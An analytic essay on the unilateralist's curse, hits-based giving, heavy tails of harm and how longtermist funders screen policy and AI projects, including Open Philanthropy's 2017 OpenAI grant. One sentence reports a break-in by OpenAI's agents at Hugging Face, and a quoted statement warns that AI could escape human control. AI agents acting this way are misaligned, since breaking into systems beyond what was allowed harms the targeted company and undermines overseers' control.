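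It also matters who the founder is. Bostrom and colleagues assume that a project is worth the same whoever carries it out, but a policy group is worth more if its leader is a tactful former civil servant than if its leader insults officials. The digital minds essay points out that this can make the unilateralist's curse worse, because people with poor judgment are more likely to start a bad project and will probably also run it badly. But an unusually capable founder can reasonably discount objections that advisers formed with an average founder in mind.

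Founders may not be too bold to begin with. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* lists forces that already discourage people from acting alone, including peer pressure, loyalty, the loss of funding or promotion, and the difficulty of finding a better way to do anything. It concludes that people who want to stop a project should argue from the specific harm it would do. Bostrom and colleagues had already conceded that the world might not have been better off if everyone had followed their principle in the past. They cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access presumably opposed leaking them. But they reply that people may remember such mavericks' successes better than their failures, and that the curse can be real even if past societies were so conformist that they benefited from it.

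*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments, with 1,518 people, on when people act alone. Elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges responded to scenarios, and members of the public played games for which the researchers could calculate the best strategy. On the whole, people acted alone too often. They went ahead when an action looked only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might have known more. But they also disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, which made them more careful when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high. Those conditions hold in much of AI safety. The experiments therefore support giving founders some warning, but they also suggest that people in a small, high-stakes field may need less of it than the simple model implies.

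Consulting others can still improve a founder's judgment even if the unilateralist's curse hardly applies to her. The digital minds essay gives the example of ten organizations that each judge a difficult question correctly 90% of the time, so all ten get it right only about 35% of the time. If internal and external criticism cut each organization's error rate from 10% to 3%, all ten would get it right about 74% of the time. These error rates are made up, but the example does not depend on anyone having a veto. Whether the curse's premises hold matters much more when a founder has heard the objections, still disagrees, and has to decide whether to stop anyway.

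### Consulting in practice

80,000 Hours tells founders to seek out informed people with good track records who will be honest about whether the founder suits the project. It also advises gathering many opinions, since a large number of non-experts can be more accurate than a few experts. Founders need contacts to get these opinions, and 80,000 Hours recommends working at an established organization first partly because newcomers will meet the advisers they need there. A newcomer without such a job may have to approach busy strangers, and she learns nothing about her plan if they don't reply.

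*Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by the LessWrong users Orpheus and hath, gives the most detailed account of the custom in AI governance. In March 2023 Orpheus began working on policy at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that tries to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. He wondered what lawmakers would think of his ideas and asked between 10 and 20 people in AI governance whether he should go to Washington. Most thought talking to policymakers was important and neglected but found the question confusing. Several encouraged him and suggested tactics. One fairly prominent person explicitly told him not to do it.

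He found the conflicting advice hard to weigh. He got his employer's permission and held 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff in May and June. Only one of his 10 to 20 advisers objected, which is at most 10%, so he could have gone ahead under either of 80,000 Hours' standards, even if the objector was predicting serious harm, which Orpheus does not say. A rule that one objection is enough to stop a project would have prevented the meetings.

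The advisers may also have known little about this particular question. Orpheus says that the vast majority of the people he asked had never spoken to congressional staff, and that the few who had spoken to them had not discussed AI risk. Their expertise was in AI risk rather than in talking to policymakers, so in the terms of the model their errors were probably large. Orpheus learned more about the practical side from people who had dealt with policymakers, from books about Congress, and from practice conversations in which he asked for blunt criticism. He also planned to hold only a few meetings at first and to continue if they seemed to go reasonably well, which limited the damage he could do if the objector was right.

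By Orpheus's own account, the meetings went well. Staff were more open-minded than he had expected. Some introduced him to colleagues or sent him drafts their offices were working on, and he met two members of Congress. But he points out that staff are supposed to be kind to visitors and would not tell him if he had left a bad impression. The one person who objected might have feared this kind of harm, which Orpheus could not see.

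He came to think that the field's culture was "overly protectionistic" toward new efforts and had slowed policy work considerably. He agreed that clumsy newcomers could undermine existing work, and he had met people interested in AI policy who lacked a basic understanding of the risks. But he thought the warnings were often too vague to use. He wanted experienced people to give newcomers tips and to explain, with examples, how things might go wrong.

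Some of the discussion was about how formal such consultation should be. In the comments on *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, Orpheus said he thought that in other circumstances he would have written a document setting out his reasoning, the people he had consulted, and the benefits and risks he knew of, and sent it to some effective altruists. One reader replied "internally screaming", presumably at the idea of writing such a document before talking to a congressional aide. It does seem excessive for a few exploratory meetings. 80,000 Hours itself says that founders can follow their own unusual views in small tests.

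Another founder, who had moved into AI safety from work on poverty and animal welfare, dropped a possible project after getting mixed advice from a group of experts. Many liked the idea, but some were worried. The worried experts' reasons did not convince the founder, who deferred to them because they had more experience in the area. A majority vote might well have approved the project. Since nobody tried it, there is no way to know whether the founder avoided a disaster or gave up something useful.

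People outside the professional field have acted with much less consultation. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, a founding director of PauseAI Australia describes being a mathematics teacher with no political connections who began volunteering with PauseAI after reading LessWrong and having some private discussions. In early 2025 the teacher began contacting politicians directly. The teacher admits that fifty people close to politicians would have been much more effective, but they were not doing it. This argument is sound if the worst possible outcome is a wasted meeting, but it doesn't address the fear that an inexperienced campaigner will make politicians less willing to listen to the next one.

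Elmore went ahead without the support of Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder. She writes that in 2023 it gave her "nonsensical reasons" for not exploring a pause, and she accuses it of serving the interests of the AI company Anthropic. Her account is angry and one-sided, and she does not say whether the funder predicted harm or only doubted that a pause was achievable. The refusal was discouraging and expensive for her, but it did not stop her from leaving her job and building PauseAI US with volunteers and other donors' money.

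Elmore was later on the other side of such a dispute. She says she expelled several people from PauseAI because they wanted to break the law and stage disruptive stunts, and that they then founded a separate group, Stop AI. According to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, Stop AI has since announced that a senior member allegedly renounced nonviolence and assaulted a colleague who had stopped him from trying to buy weapons. The group denounced his actions and warned the authorities and AI companies. More consultation would hardly have prevented Stop AI from forming, because its founders already knew that Elmore objected.

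## Large harms, large successes and hits-based giving

Under the consultation rule, a worried minority can stop a project. Two years before 80,000 Hours published its guide, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, recommended nearly the opposite. In *Hits-based giving* (Karnofsky, 2016), he wrote that he would rather have individuals pursue the ideas that excite them, and let the better ideas gain support as their value becomes clear, than have everyone agree first.

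### The case for long shots

Hits-based giving means accepting that most grants will fail because a few great successes can make up for the failures. Karnofsky compares two imaginary grants of $1 million. One is certain to prevent 500 early deaths. The other has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Both prevent 500 deaths in expectation, so he considers them equally good. If the possible success was large enough, Open Philanthropy was willing to fund work that was more than 90% likely to fail.

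Karnofsky expected that the best grants would often be long shots. Philanthropists don't have to make a profit or justify themselves to a wide audience, so they can support ideas that are too early or too strange for companies and governments. Venture capitalists make money by backing long shots. A few past donors also achieved enormous effects with grants that had no clear reason to succeed. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the agricultural research behind the Green Revolution, which many people credit with saving more than a billion lives. Katharine McCormick was, by one author's account, the sole funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill.

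This led him to habits that would look bad in most funders. He did not insist on strong evidence, defer to experts or avoid controversy, because such rules would have excluded the greatest successes. He would not stop taking advice from friends, though he wanted staff to disclose their connections. He also wanted as few people as possible to make each decision, ideally just the person who knew the subject best. He thought a compromise among many people would usually be defensible but seldom extraordinary.

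Karnofsky advised grantmakers to imagine the worst plausible result of a grant as well as the best, and to look harder for objections when the worst was very bad. He also warned that a project may lack other funders because they had good reasons to refuse it, which is much the same worry as the unilateralist's curse. But his historical examples can't show how common harm is because, as he said, he picked them for the size of their effects, regardless of whether the effects were good. One example is the conservative legal movement in the United States, which some readers will count as a great success and others as a great harm.

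Wildeford (2016), in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, summarized the approach as one in which 90% of grants have zero impact, and offered $1,500 toward a study of how many succeed. The weakness of this summary is that it assumes unsuccessful grants have no effect, when some could do harm. If Karnofsky's second grant also had a 5% chance of causing 5,000 deaths, its expected value would fall from 500 lives to 250, and at a 10% chance it would fall to zero.

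### Anti-unicorns

Jan Kulveit made this objection in *How x-risk projects are different from startups* (2019). Start-up investors look for "unicorns", young companies that become worth more than $1 billion, and they can afford many failures because they lose only what they put in. Kulveit pointed out that projects meant to influence the long-term future can do harm many orders of magnitude larger than the project itself, so their funders also have to worry about "anti-unicorns".

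The comparison slightly understates the harm start-ups can do. An investor can lose only the money invested, but a company can hurt customers and bystanders far more than it hurts its investors, as FTX did. A funder who wants to improve the world differs from a venture capitalist mainly in having to count harm to strangers when judging a project.

Kulveit also thought that the most harmful projects might be the ones that succeed on their own terms. A competent team carries out its plan and changes the world in a way that is wrong, but not obviously so. In one of his hypothetical examples, a group persuades an international regulator to certify AI systems as safe before anyone has done the basic research. The better the group is at lobbying, the more officials will trust a worthless certificate. A funder who backs many teams and judges only whether they can execute their plans will do nothing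 to prevent this.

Kulveit's other examples include publishing dangerous research, giving bad strategic advice to important AI developers, and spreading a distorted version of effective altruism in a major country. He said he could probably list ten real projects or actions with large risks, but thought naming them would cause controversy and not be very useful. Without the names, readers could not check how often such projects occur or whether they had done the harm he feared. He also thought people had already oversimplified earlier warnings, and added that his post did not mean "do not start projects".

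### Heavy tails on both sides

Daniel Kokotajlo and Alexandra Oprea turned the worry into a general argument in *Counterproductive Altruism: The Other Heavy Tail* (2020). A distribution has a heavy tail when extreme values are common enough to make up much of the total. Effective altruists believe that some charities do far more good than the rest, which implies a heavy right tail. Kokotajlo and Oprea argue that there is probably also a heavy left tail of projects that do orders of magnitude more harm than ordinary bad ones.

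They first show that each of the usual reasons for believing in the right tail also supports a left one. Effective altruists point to spectacular successes, but history has spectacular disasters too. They also cite studies that found huge differences between programs, and note that charity has no efficient market to direct money to the best opportunities. Without such a market, harmful charities can also keep their funding.

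One of Kokotajlo and Oprea's own arguments concerns crowding out. Suppose a founder pursues a goal worth 1,000 units of good. She has a 10% chance of achieving it when nobody else would have, and a 2% chance of displacing a better founder who would have succeeded. Her expected contribution is 100 − 20 = 80 units, so she should go ahead, even though her worst outcome is a loss of 1,000 units, as large as the gain from her best outcome.

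Another argument is that effects multiply. The value of a program may depend on the number of people it reaches, the effect on each person and how long the effect lasts. Multiplying many such factors produces a few very large results and many small ones. The distribution has a left tail of large harms if one factor can be negative, but not if every factor is positive, because the product is then positive too. A campaign that reaches a million people and has a lasting effect on them will do enormous harm if that effect is bad, because reach and duration multiply harm as well as benefit.

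The best example of a type of project, or even the typical one, therefore doesn't show whether that type does good overall. If 99 projects each do 1 unit of good and the hundredth does 200 units of harm, the group does 101 units of net harm. Kokotajlo and Oprea also conclude that preventing a disastrous project can be one of the best things an altruist does.

I find nothing in the argument that fixes how heavy the left tail is.

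Large harms could be much rarer than large successes, because founders are trying to help and most have some idea of whether their work will do good or harm. Kokotajlo and Oprea acknowledge that in the crowding-out case, the chance of backfiring may be smaller than the chance of success.

### When gambles average out

A funder can reply that the successes in a large portfolio will outweigh the occasional disaster. Suppose that 10% of projects are worth +100, 5% are worth −100, and the rest are worth nothing. The average project is then worth +5. A funder who supports a single project has a 5% chance of doing harm. With 100 independent projects, the chance that the portfolio does more harm than good is between 7% and 8%, but the expected gain is 500. With 1,000 projects, the chance of an overall loss is less than one in 10,000.

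This reply is correct if the average is positive and the projects really are independent. It fails when they share a reputation. Suppose that each project has a 10% chance of producing 100 units of good, and a 1% chance of causing a scandal so bad that it wipes out the good done by all of them. The expected total for n projects is

10n × 0.99^n

A hundred projects have a total expected value of 366 units, but two hundred have only 268, because each added project makes a scandal more likely. Beyond about a hundred projects, the added risk outweighs the added successes. These figures assume that a scandal wipes out the value of every project. Real scandals are less destructive, and even FTX's collapse did not wipe out every project in the movement. The less a scandal destroys, the more projects a funder can safely support.

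The reply also fails if one project can cause a catastrophe that no later success could repair, such as human extinction. Even if no project can do that, a good record is weak evidence of safety when the feared harm is rare and huge. Suppose that 10% of projects are worth +100 and one in 500 is worth −10,000. The average is 10 − 20 = −10, so the funder should stop. But there is an 82% chance that the first 100 projects will include no disaster, and the funder will then see an average of about +10 per project.

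### What a screen can achieve

A funder can try to screen out harmful projects before paying for them. Suppose a screen applied to the first portfolio stops 80% of the harmful projects but also 40% of the successes, because some of the best ideas look alarming. Out of 100 projects, it lets through six of the ten successes and one of the five harmful ones. The total is 600 − 100 = 500, or +5 per project considered, the same as without the screen.

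The result depends on how common harm is:

| Share of projects that do harm | Average value without the screen | Average value with the screen |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | +8 | +5.6 |
| 5% | +5 | +5 |
| 10% | 0 | +4 |

The same screen is a serious mistake in the first row and a great help in the last. It is worth using only if it stops harmful projects at a higher rate than successful ones, and if harm is common enough to justify losing the successes it also stops. A screen that stopped 40% of both would cut the average in the middle row from +5 to +3.

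The size of the harm matters as much as its frequency. If each harmful project were worth −1,000 instead of −100, the original screen would have a net benefit if more than one project in 200 did harm. The dispute over heavy left tails therefore affects how strictly projects should be screened. Someone who expects harms to be about as large as successes should want a light screen in a field where harms are rare. Someone who fears harms ten times as large should accept a stricter screen, even if it blocks many successes.

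Kulveit's point about competent teams implies that the screen is harder to make accurate. Judging founders by their skill mostly removes projects that would have come to nothing. This frees money for something better, but it leaves both the unicorns and the anti-unicorns. To stop the anti-unicorns, a grantmaker has to judge whether the plan itself would make the world better.

### The grant to OpenAI

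Open Philanthropy faced that problem in March 2017, when it announced a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit research laboratory. The grant came with a seat on the board, which Karnofsky took. Open Philanthropy said it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, especially the chance to influence OpenAI's approach to safety and governance. It also thought general support for OpenAI would probably do good on its own.

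The OpenAI grant was a pure example of hits-based giving. At an Open Philanthropy event that June, Karnofsky called the approach a consistent theme of all the organization's work. It disclosed that he lived with Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, two OpenAI researchers who advised Open Philanthropy, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. By his own principles, these ties were no reason to refuse a promising grant, but they made it harder for outsiders to trust his judgment of this one.

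Hoffman's early critique, *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, argued that OpenAI drew attention and resources away from groups working directly on the safety of superintelligent AI, and predicted that these groups would find it harder to raise money. Funding for safety has continued since. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) funds Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI company Hugging Face. Redwood's grant is $36 million, slightly more than OpenAI's was.

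The more serious charge is that the grant helped start a dangerous race to build more powerful AI. Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for the grant, reviewed correspondence from the time and discussed it with Karnofsky. He concluded that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have raised its next round of funding and created its for-profit company sooner. He hoped that taking part had slowed AI development and was skeptical that it had sped it up. He also saw effectively no chance that OpenAI would never have started without the grant, but this does little to answer the charge, since OpenAI had launched before the grant.

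The grant was large for OpenAI at the time. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its expenses, so it spent about $32 million in total. Spread evenly over three years, the grant would have covered almost a third of that year's expenses. But OpenAI's first backers had pledged up to $1 billion, so it might have replaced the money easily.

The grant may have mattered more as an endorsement, if it encouraged effective altruists to work at OpenAI. One defender of the grant guessed that such employees had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years, though he did not think most of them were there because of the grant. He also argued that making OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend, would be well worth making AI arrive 0.001% faster, but he admitted that the real acceleration was probably much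 greater. A critic's instinct was that even a 0.1% acceleration would outweigh the gain. Neither had any way to measure the two effects, and whether the grant did more good than harm depends on both.

The board seat looked most valuable in November 2023, when the board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Karnofsky had left by then because Daniela Amodei, now his wife, had co-founded a rival company, Anthropic. Helen Toner, formerly of Open Philanthropy, was among the directors who voted to remove Altman. He returned within days, and Toner lost her seat. Critics concluded that the influence Open Philanthropy had bought achieved little when it was most needed. A defender replied that Altman might well have stayed out, and that a fair judgment of the original gamble should give some credit for that chance.

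OpenAI's nonprofit kept some power when the company restructured in 2025. According to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a podcast episode recorded that November, it has direct authority over safety decisions through a committee and received a 26% stake worth about $130 billion. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a *New York Times* report on how much its wealth has grown since then. Davidmanheim's *$1 billion is not enough* (2026) is much more critical, noting that the nonprofit exchanged full ownership for a minority stake, which some people have called the largest theft in history. The 2017 grant deserves little credit or blame for this, because OpenAI was already a nonprofit when Open Philanthropy got involved.

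Christiano joined the OpenAI nonprofit's board in September 2026 to serve on the safety committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that AI could soon escape human control and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make the risk acceptable. He joined because he believed OpenAI could still reduce the danger significantly, which is close to the case for the original grant. Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, still thinks people inside a leading AI company can make the technology safer, as he explained in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*.

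In Patel's *Holden Karnofsky* (2023), an interview recorded before Altman's dismissal, Karnofsky called it "highly debatable" whether OpenAI had been bad for the world. He argued that the grant was a separate question, because much of its purpose was to take part in OpenAI's early decisions. The distinction is fair, but he and Moskovitz were both assessing their own decision.

OpenAI fits Kulveit's description of a possible anti-unicorn, since it had a competent team that achieved a great deal and changed the world. It fits Karnofsky's description of a hit equally well. If informed people still cannot agree on which it was, no screen in 2017 could have classified it reliably, and a screen for inexperienced founders would not have excluded it. Open Philanthropy had planned informal yearly reviews, and a deeper one before any renewal, of whether OpenAI was reducing the risks from AI or the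 partnership was helping it to do so. Open Philanthropy made no further grant to OpenAI and does not appear to have published a review.

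## How grantmakers screen projects for downside risk

Most applicants ask for far less money than OpenAI received, and funders have much less time to study each one. In December 2020 the Long-Term Future Fund, whose managers were then volunteers, explained in a public question session how it chose projects. Each manager scored a project from −5 to +5, with zero meaning no impact, and the fund supported projects that averaged at least 2.5. A manager who feared harm could give a lower score, but the score did not show whether she thought the project was dangerous or merely useless.

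One manager estimated that concern about significant harm affected fewer than 10% of the fund's decisions, though the share was higher in community building, biosecurity and policy. Linch (2023), writing from inside the fund, similarly reported in *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* that it mainly rejected projects because the expected results did not justify the cost. A disappointed observer and the fund's managers argued in public about the screening of policy projects for harm.

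### The 2022 dispute over policy work

Sam Hilton, who had worked on policy in Britain and posts on the EA Forum as weeatquince, began the argument with *Some concerns about policy work funding and the Long Term Future Fund* (2022). According to EA Funds' *August 2019* (2019), he had already received $60,000 from the fund on behalf of a group called HIPE, to place someone in government who would help civil servants do more good.

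Hilton thought the fund was inviting applications for policy work that it would almost never support. He found one grant for influencing policy in its public reports, made in 2019, and the fund told him of at least one more. He knew of five applicants it had rejected: someone at an established think tank, three groups that wanted to start something like a think tank, and a group planning a mass campaign. All five looked competent to him, and one later got money from FTX.

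Several applicants had also told him about feedback they could do little with. They heard that the fund saw high downside risks but could not explain them, or that it wanted to fund the project but an anonymous person had vetoed it. Some heard that new policy projects were too risky, and others that such projects might succeed and then be hard to shut down if the fund stopped liking them.

Asya Bergal, who chaired the fund, confirmed much of this. She said the fund regularly supported policy research, but that her bar was much higher for projects that deal with policymakers. She could think of three grants for work with policymakers in the previous year, two of them to new projects. The Long-Term Future Fund (2023) reported making about 250 grants in 2022, so such work made up only about 1% of the total.

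That share is low, but nobody has published the number of applications, so it doesn't show how often the fund rejected them. Public reports also understate policy funding. Oliver Habryka, another fund manager, said that nearly all policy applicants asked the fund not to publish a write-up, and that it often referred the good ones to private donors. Hilton called his evidence circumstantial. Bergal's admission that she applied a higher bar is much stronger evidence than his count of grants.

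Applicants could easily have missed that bar. The fund's website listed "policy analysis, advocacy" among the work it supported. Habryka pointed out that this did not explicitly include policy advocacy, and Hilton replied that a casual reader would think it did. The page for the fund's successor, EA Funds' Transformative AI Fund, has nearly the same list.

Bergal also set a higher bar for organizations than for other projects, because an organization may carry on after the fund has decided it is not worth supporting. But it can carry on only if somebody else pays for it, and those donors may be right to support it. A questioner in the Long-Term Future Fund's 2020 session had already objected to this kind of caution. The questioner said that companies put together imperfect teams quickly and disband them if they fail, while effective altruists seem to expect nonprofits to last forever and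 so have to be very sure before starting one. Bergal agreed, and suggested a safety net so that founders could close a project without fearing for their livelihoods. A grant with an agreed review date and some money for winding down would address her worry more directly than a refusal.

### Advisers and withheld reasons

For borderline policy grants, Bergal relied heavily on people who worked in policy, giving more weight to those whose judgment she trusted. They knew things she did not, and she considered them stakeholders because a badly run project could spoil their own work. But she found that they disagreed surprisingly often about which projects were good, so the outcome depended heavily on whom she asked. Habryka said the fund rarely consulted more than one or two experts, and that in policy and biosecurity a negative opinion probably meant no grant. Hilton feared that when a funder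 consulted several experts, their separate objections would add up to a stricter bar than any one of them would set.

A commenter on *Some concerns about policy work funding and the Long Term Future Fund* noted that all four managers listed on the website had computer science degrees and none had policy experience. The list was out of date, because the fund had recently added Rebecca Kagan, who had worked in federal agencies, think tanks and campaigns. A manager with that background can question an adviser's objection that a computer scientist might have to take on trust.

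Bergal confirmed that the fund had sometimes rejected a project because of something an individual had said about it, without telling the applicant who had said it or what they had said. A year later, Linch defended such silence more fully, arguing that some information is private and that writing up a rejection takes time and can look like an attack on someone with less power. Linch added that other funders may treat one manager's subjective opinion as settled fact, and that good applicants may stay away if they expect public criticism.

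His anonymized cases make the defense more convincing, because they involve findings that few people would want a funder to ignore or post online. In one, an academic presented a line of research as new, but a scientist in a neighboring field told Linch it was common there. In another, a different grantmaker worried about a project leader's professional competence in a field where mistakes would do serious harm. In a third, Linch looked into rumors a colleague had passed on and found problems of integrity or character serious enough to refuse the grant.

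In another case, Linch had some milder worries about an applicant and was still trying to investigate when he learned that another funder had already funded the project, apparently without the same checks. He followed up later and was reasonably sure that none of his worries had come true. A funder seldom learns whether its worries would have come true, because a project it turns down often never happens.

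Grantmakers in the discussion proposed sharing their doubts with each other privately instead of publishing them. A commenter called Yellow objected that most of the reasons against publishing a doubt also apply to sharing it privately, since a subjective opinion can spread just as far and the applicant has no chance to answer it. Yellow thought funders should usually either state a doubt publicly or drop it. Linch, however, would tell other funders about evidence of bad character, or an expert opinion they could not easily get, but not simply that a proposal had fallen below his fund's bar.

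A fund that wants to protect a source has good reason to withhold the person's name, but less reason to tell an applicant only that her project has "high downside risks". It can usually say whether it fears a leak of sensitive information, a clumsy meeting or a bad policy, so that the applicant can fix the problem or explain why it does not arise. In a very small field, even that could reveal who complained, so some silence is unavoidable. EA Funds has promised quarterly reports on what the new fund supports and why, but representative write-ups of successful applications will not help people who were refused.

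### The four harms

Bergal named four ways a project that deals with policymakers could do harm. It could push bad policies, make an issue partisan, leave a poor impression of people who care about the long-term future, or take up space that a better project would have filled. Ian David Moss, who knew how at least three effective altruist grantmakers worked, thought that all four risks were real but that funders overrated them, especially for young projects in Western democracies.

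Moss argued that a newcomer's bad policy idea will probably fail before it becomes law, because it has to win over many of the lobbyists, officials, journalists and think tanks trying to influence the same decisions. Bergal agreed that harm from bad policies was very unlikely for most grants, and that it tended to occur when a project was unusually successful. But Moss's argument also weakens the case for funding the project, because a small group that can hardly ever get a bad policy adopted will also find it hard to get a good one adopted.

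Partisanship also requires a project to attract a lot of attention, and Bergal thought it equally unlikely for most grants. Moss expected election campaigns to cause it much more often than ordinary policy work would.

They disagreed more about poor impressions. Moss thought an off-putting or incompetent advocate would make little progress and so do little damage. Bergal replied that people who want to meet policymakers often manage to get someone's attention, and that the person they meet will form an impression whether or not any policy changes. Her reply is the better one, because Orpheus held at least 50 meetings with congressional staff in two months although he was new to the work, and a less tactful visitor might have got many of the same appointments. It is less clear how much one bad meeting matters, since staff meet a great many advocates and may forget most of them.

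Moss also thought that media coverage and famous supporters, including several billionaires, would shape policymakers' opinions far more than any small project could. He offered this as reassurance in August 2022. FTX's collapse three months later undercut his optimism, but it supports his view of what matters most for a movement's reputation.

On the risk of taking up space, Moss pointed out that policymakers hear from huge numbers of people, so one more group will not block others' only channel to them. Bergal was thinking of the effect on other longtermists. She had seen people hold back from a project, or feel obliged to work through an existing one, because someone else had started first. In 2020 she called the problem "fairly rare" and expected it mostly in policy and movement-building. It is also the easiest of the four risks to reduce, since a funder can announce that it would gladly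 support a second group.

Making a poor impression and crowding out other projects deserve more attention from funders than the other two harms, because a project can cause either even if it achieves nothing. For example, a group that never changes a law can still irritate an official or discourage a rival group.

### Little to gain

Bergal mainly replied that Moss had assumed too much about the benefits. None of the rejected projects she could remember seemed to have a huge upside. She thought their policy proposals were not very good, and that the particular person or plan also posed some risk of harm.

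The fund's bar is a score of 2.5. A project that a manager would score at 2 if it could do no harm would fall below the bar even without the risk. A project that would score 3 but loses a point for risk also ends up at 2, but it falls below the bar because of the risk. Bergal was saying that the rejected projects were mostly of the first kind. If so, Hilton's five cases provide little evidence about excessive caution.

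Hilton disputed this too. He said he had never been short of safe proposals to advocate, and pointed to a database of more than 250 policy ideas for reducing existential risk. On AI, he suggested that governments be careful about military uses and hire staff who understood the risks. He agreed that AI policy in Britain had only a minimal chance of reducing the risk of extinction. None of the five applications he knew of focused on AI, while Bergal said that many of the projects she had rejected did, so they may have been arguing about different groups. A commenter named Luke, who knew a fair amount about AI policy grants, broadly sided with Bergal.

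Habryka's doubts went further, and he described himself as probably the fund's greatest skeptic of policy work. He had seen attempts to place smart people in government fail quite a few times, and many people who worked in government had told him it was hard to think clearly there. He considered it somewhat uncooperative to "get our guys into government", and he took policy groups' dislike of publicity as a further sign that some of their work was adversarial. He also could not think of any real policy successes for the long-term future, so he wanted applicants to explain how they would overcome the usual obstacles.

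The question is fair, and Habryka said he asked AI alignment researchers much the same thing. The lack of successes is weaker evidence, since the field was young and its results were slow and hard to trace. Hilton, who admitted he was biased, thought a parliamentary group on future generations that the fund had supported had improved British policy. He estimated that it achieved one change for every £35,000 it spent. Habryka's skepticism cannot explain many of the refusals by itself, because Bergal had made him the main evaluator for almost none of the policy applications.

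### Partisanship and elections

Moss offered one test case, Carrick Flynn's 2022 run for Congress as a Democrat on themes from effective altruism, supported by two of the party's largest donors. Moss considered it one of the riskiest things the movement had done, but he saw almost no sign that longtermism had become a partisan cause. However, Flynn lost the primary, so Republicans never had to run against him. Moss was also writing only a few months later, and he acknowledged that the question was still unsettled.

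Moss's distinction between elections and ordinary policy work makes sense, even though one lost primary is weak evidence for it. A candidate who wins a primary has to run against the other party, whereas a three-person nonprofit can brief officials from both. A funder has reason to scrutinize an election campaign or a group that works with only one party, but concerns about partisanship are a poor reason to refuse a group that advises both.

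Legal problems may be the more lasting obstacle. The Long-Term Future Fund's departing head found some grants legally complex, including those for work close to policy and nonpartisan advocacy.

### Speeding up AI

Grantmakers screen technical projects differently. In the Long-Term Future Fund's 2020 session, Bergal listed types of potentially harmful projects, starting with those that speed up a risky technology without speeding up safety even more. By this standard, a discovery that brought dangerous AI one month closer could still be worth funding if it brought the means of controlling it three months closer.

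The same test can apply well beyond AI research. In 2022, a commenter suggested that removing lead from the air was a policy success for the long-term future because lead lowers IQ. Habryka said he would worry about whether such a policy sped up dangerous technologies more than it helped people handle them, though he thought removing lead did better on this test than most things.

The benefits and risks of AI research are difficult to compare because the same work often produces both. Researchers who wanted AI to do what people intend did much to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. The technique also helped turn language models into products that hundreds of millions of people use. A grantmaker reading the original proposal would have had to guess the size of both effects.

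Linch described one application that failed this screen. It had a lot of buzzwords and a few endorsements from people in the community, but after reading it carefully and discussing it, he and his colleagues could not tell how the work differed from ordinary research on making AI more capable. The fund could have refused it without deciding that it was dangerous, because if companies are already doing the same work on a vast scale, one more researcher will hardly speed them up and the main loss is the grant money.

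Screening matters more when an idea is new and would help both safety and capabilities. Such proposals are often the most promising, so a strict screen could block some of the field's best research. Habryka thought that one more bad alignment project was less risky than one more bad policy project. That seems right for useless research, which other people can ignore, but it is less convincing for a finding that makes AI more powerful, since other people will use it.

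### What a written assessment adds

Well before his dispute with the fund, Hilton (2019), in *Managing risk in the EA policy space*, divided policy risks into bad policy, damage to reputations and information hazards. He had met funders who avoided anything to do with policy, and inexperienced people who were planning campaigns that could do harm. He urged funders to support policy work and to draw on the wider movement's expertise when choosing which work to fund.

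He thought the risk usually came less from a policy itself than from how someone promoted it. Offering an idea as one of several in a memo is safer than leading a campaign for it, and a right-wing idea is less likely to divide the parties if a left-wing politician proposes it. People who asked him for "low risk" policies often seemed to mean small ones, but he thought a large reform with good evidence could be safer than a small, new one. To judge risk this way, a grantmaker has to know what a group will do and whom it will meet. Bergal gave more weight to the applicants' seniority, whereas Hilton reported that policy people saw a drawback in seniority, since senior figures bring political baggage and junior ones attract less notice.

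Moss wanted grantmakers to put such judgments in writing, describing each way a project could do harm, estimating how likely it is, and comparing the total with an equally detailed estimate of the benefits. He also wanted them to consider what happens if they refuse, because another adviser, perhaps one with much worse ideas, may get the official's attention instead. Moss said that the grantmakers he knew almost never assessed this risk, and Hilton added that funders could miss brief opportunities such as the one COVID-19 created.

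Take the software engineer who wants to advise governments on AI. A grantmaker might write down three outcomes, measured against what would happen without her group:

| Outcome | Probability | Value | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials adopt a useful policy | 10% | +100 | +10 |
| An important office stops listening to AI safety groups | 5% | −60 | −3 |
| A better group decides not to start | 4% | −50 | −2 |
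| **Total** | | | **+5** |

The numbers are invented, but they show which estimate affects the decision most. If the chance of success is really 5%, the total falls to zero. If the chance of alienating an important office is twice as high as the grantmaker thought, the total is still +2. She should therefore spend her remaining time assessing whether the policy is any good, which Bergal said had usually decided the matter. The table can also be used to value precautions. An experienced communications adviser who halved the risk of alienating the office would add 1.5 units, and the grant could include the adviser's fee. Hilton had complained that funders overlooked this way of making a project safer.

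Bergal said that quantified assessments would be nice to have, but that the fund's limited time was best spent on projects with an unusually high upside. Moss accepted that such assessments were too much to expect of EA Funds. Habryka had found in his own work that a useful set of forecasts took at least five to ten hours, which is a lot for a $40,000 grant that is obviously good or obviously weak. The effort makes more sense for the few promising projects that a grantmaker is about to refuse for fear of harm.

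For those, even half a page would help. The grantmaker could state the feared harm without naming the person who raised it, and the applicant could reply before the decision was final. She could also write down what she expects to go wrong, and by when. If another funder then supports the project, as happened in Linch's case, she can check a year later whether she was right.

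## Whether a shortage of vetting held projects back

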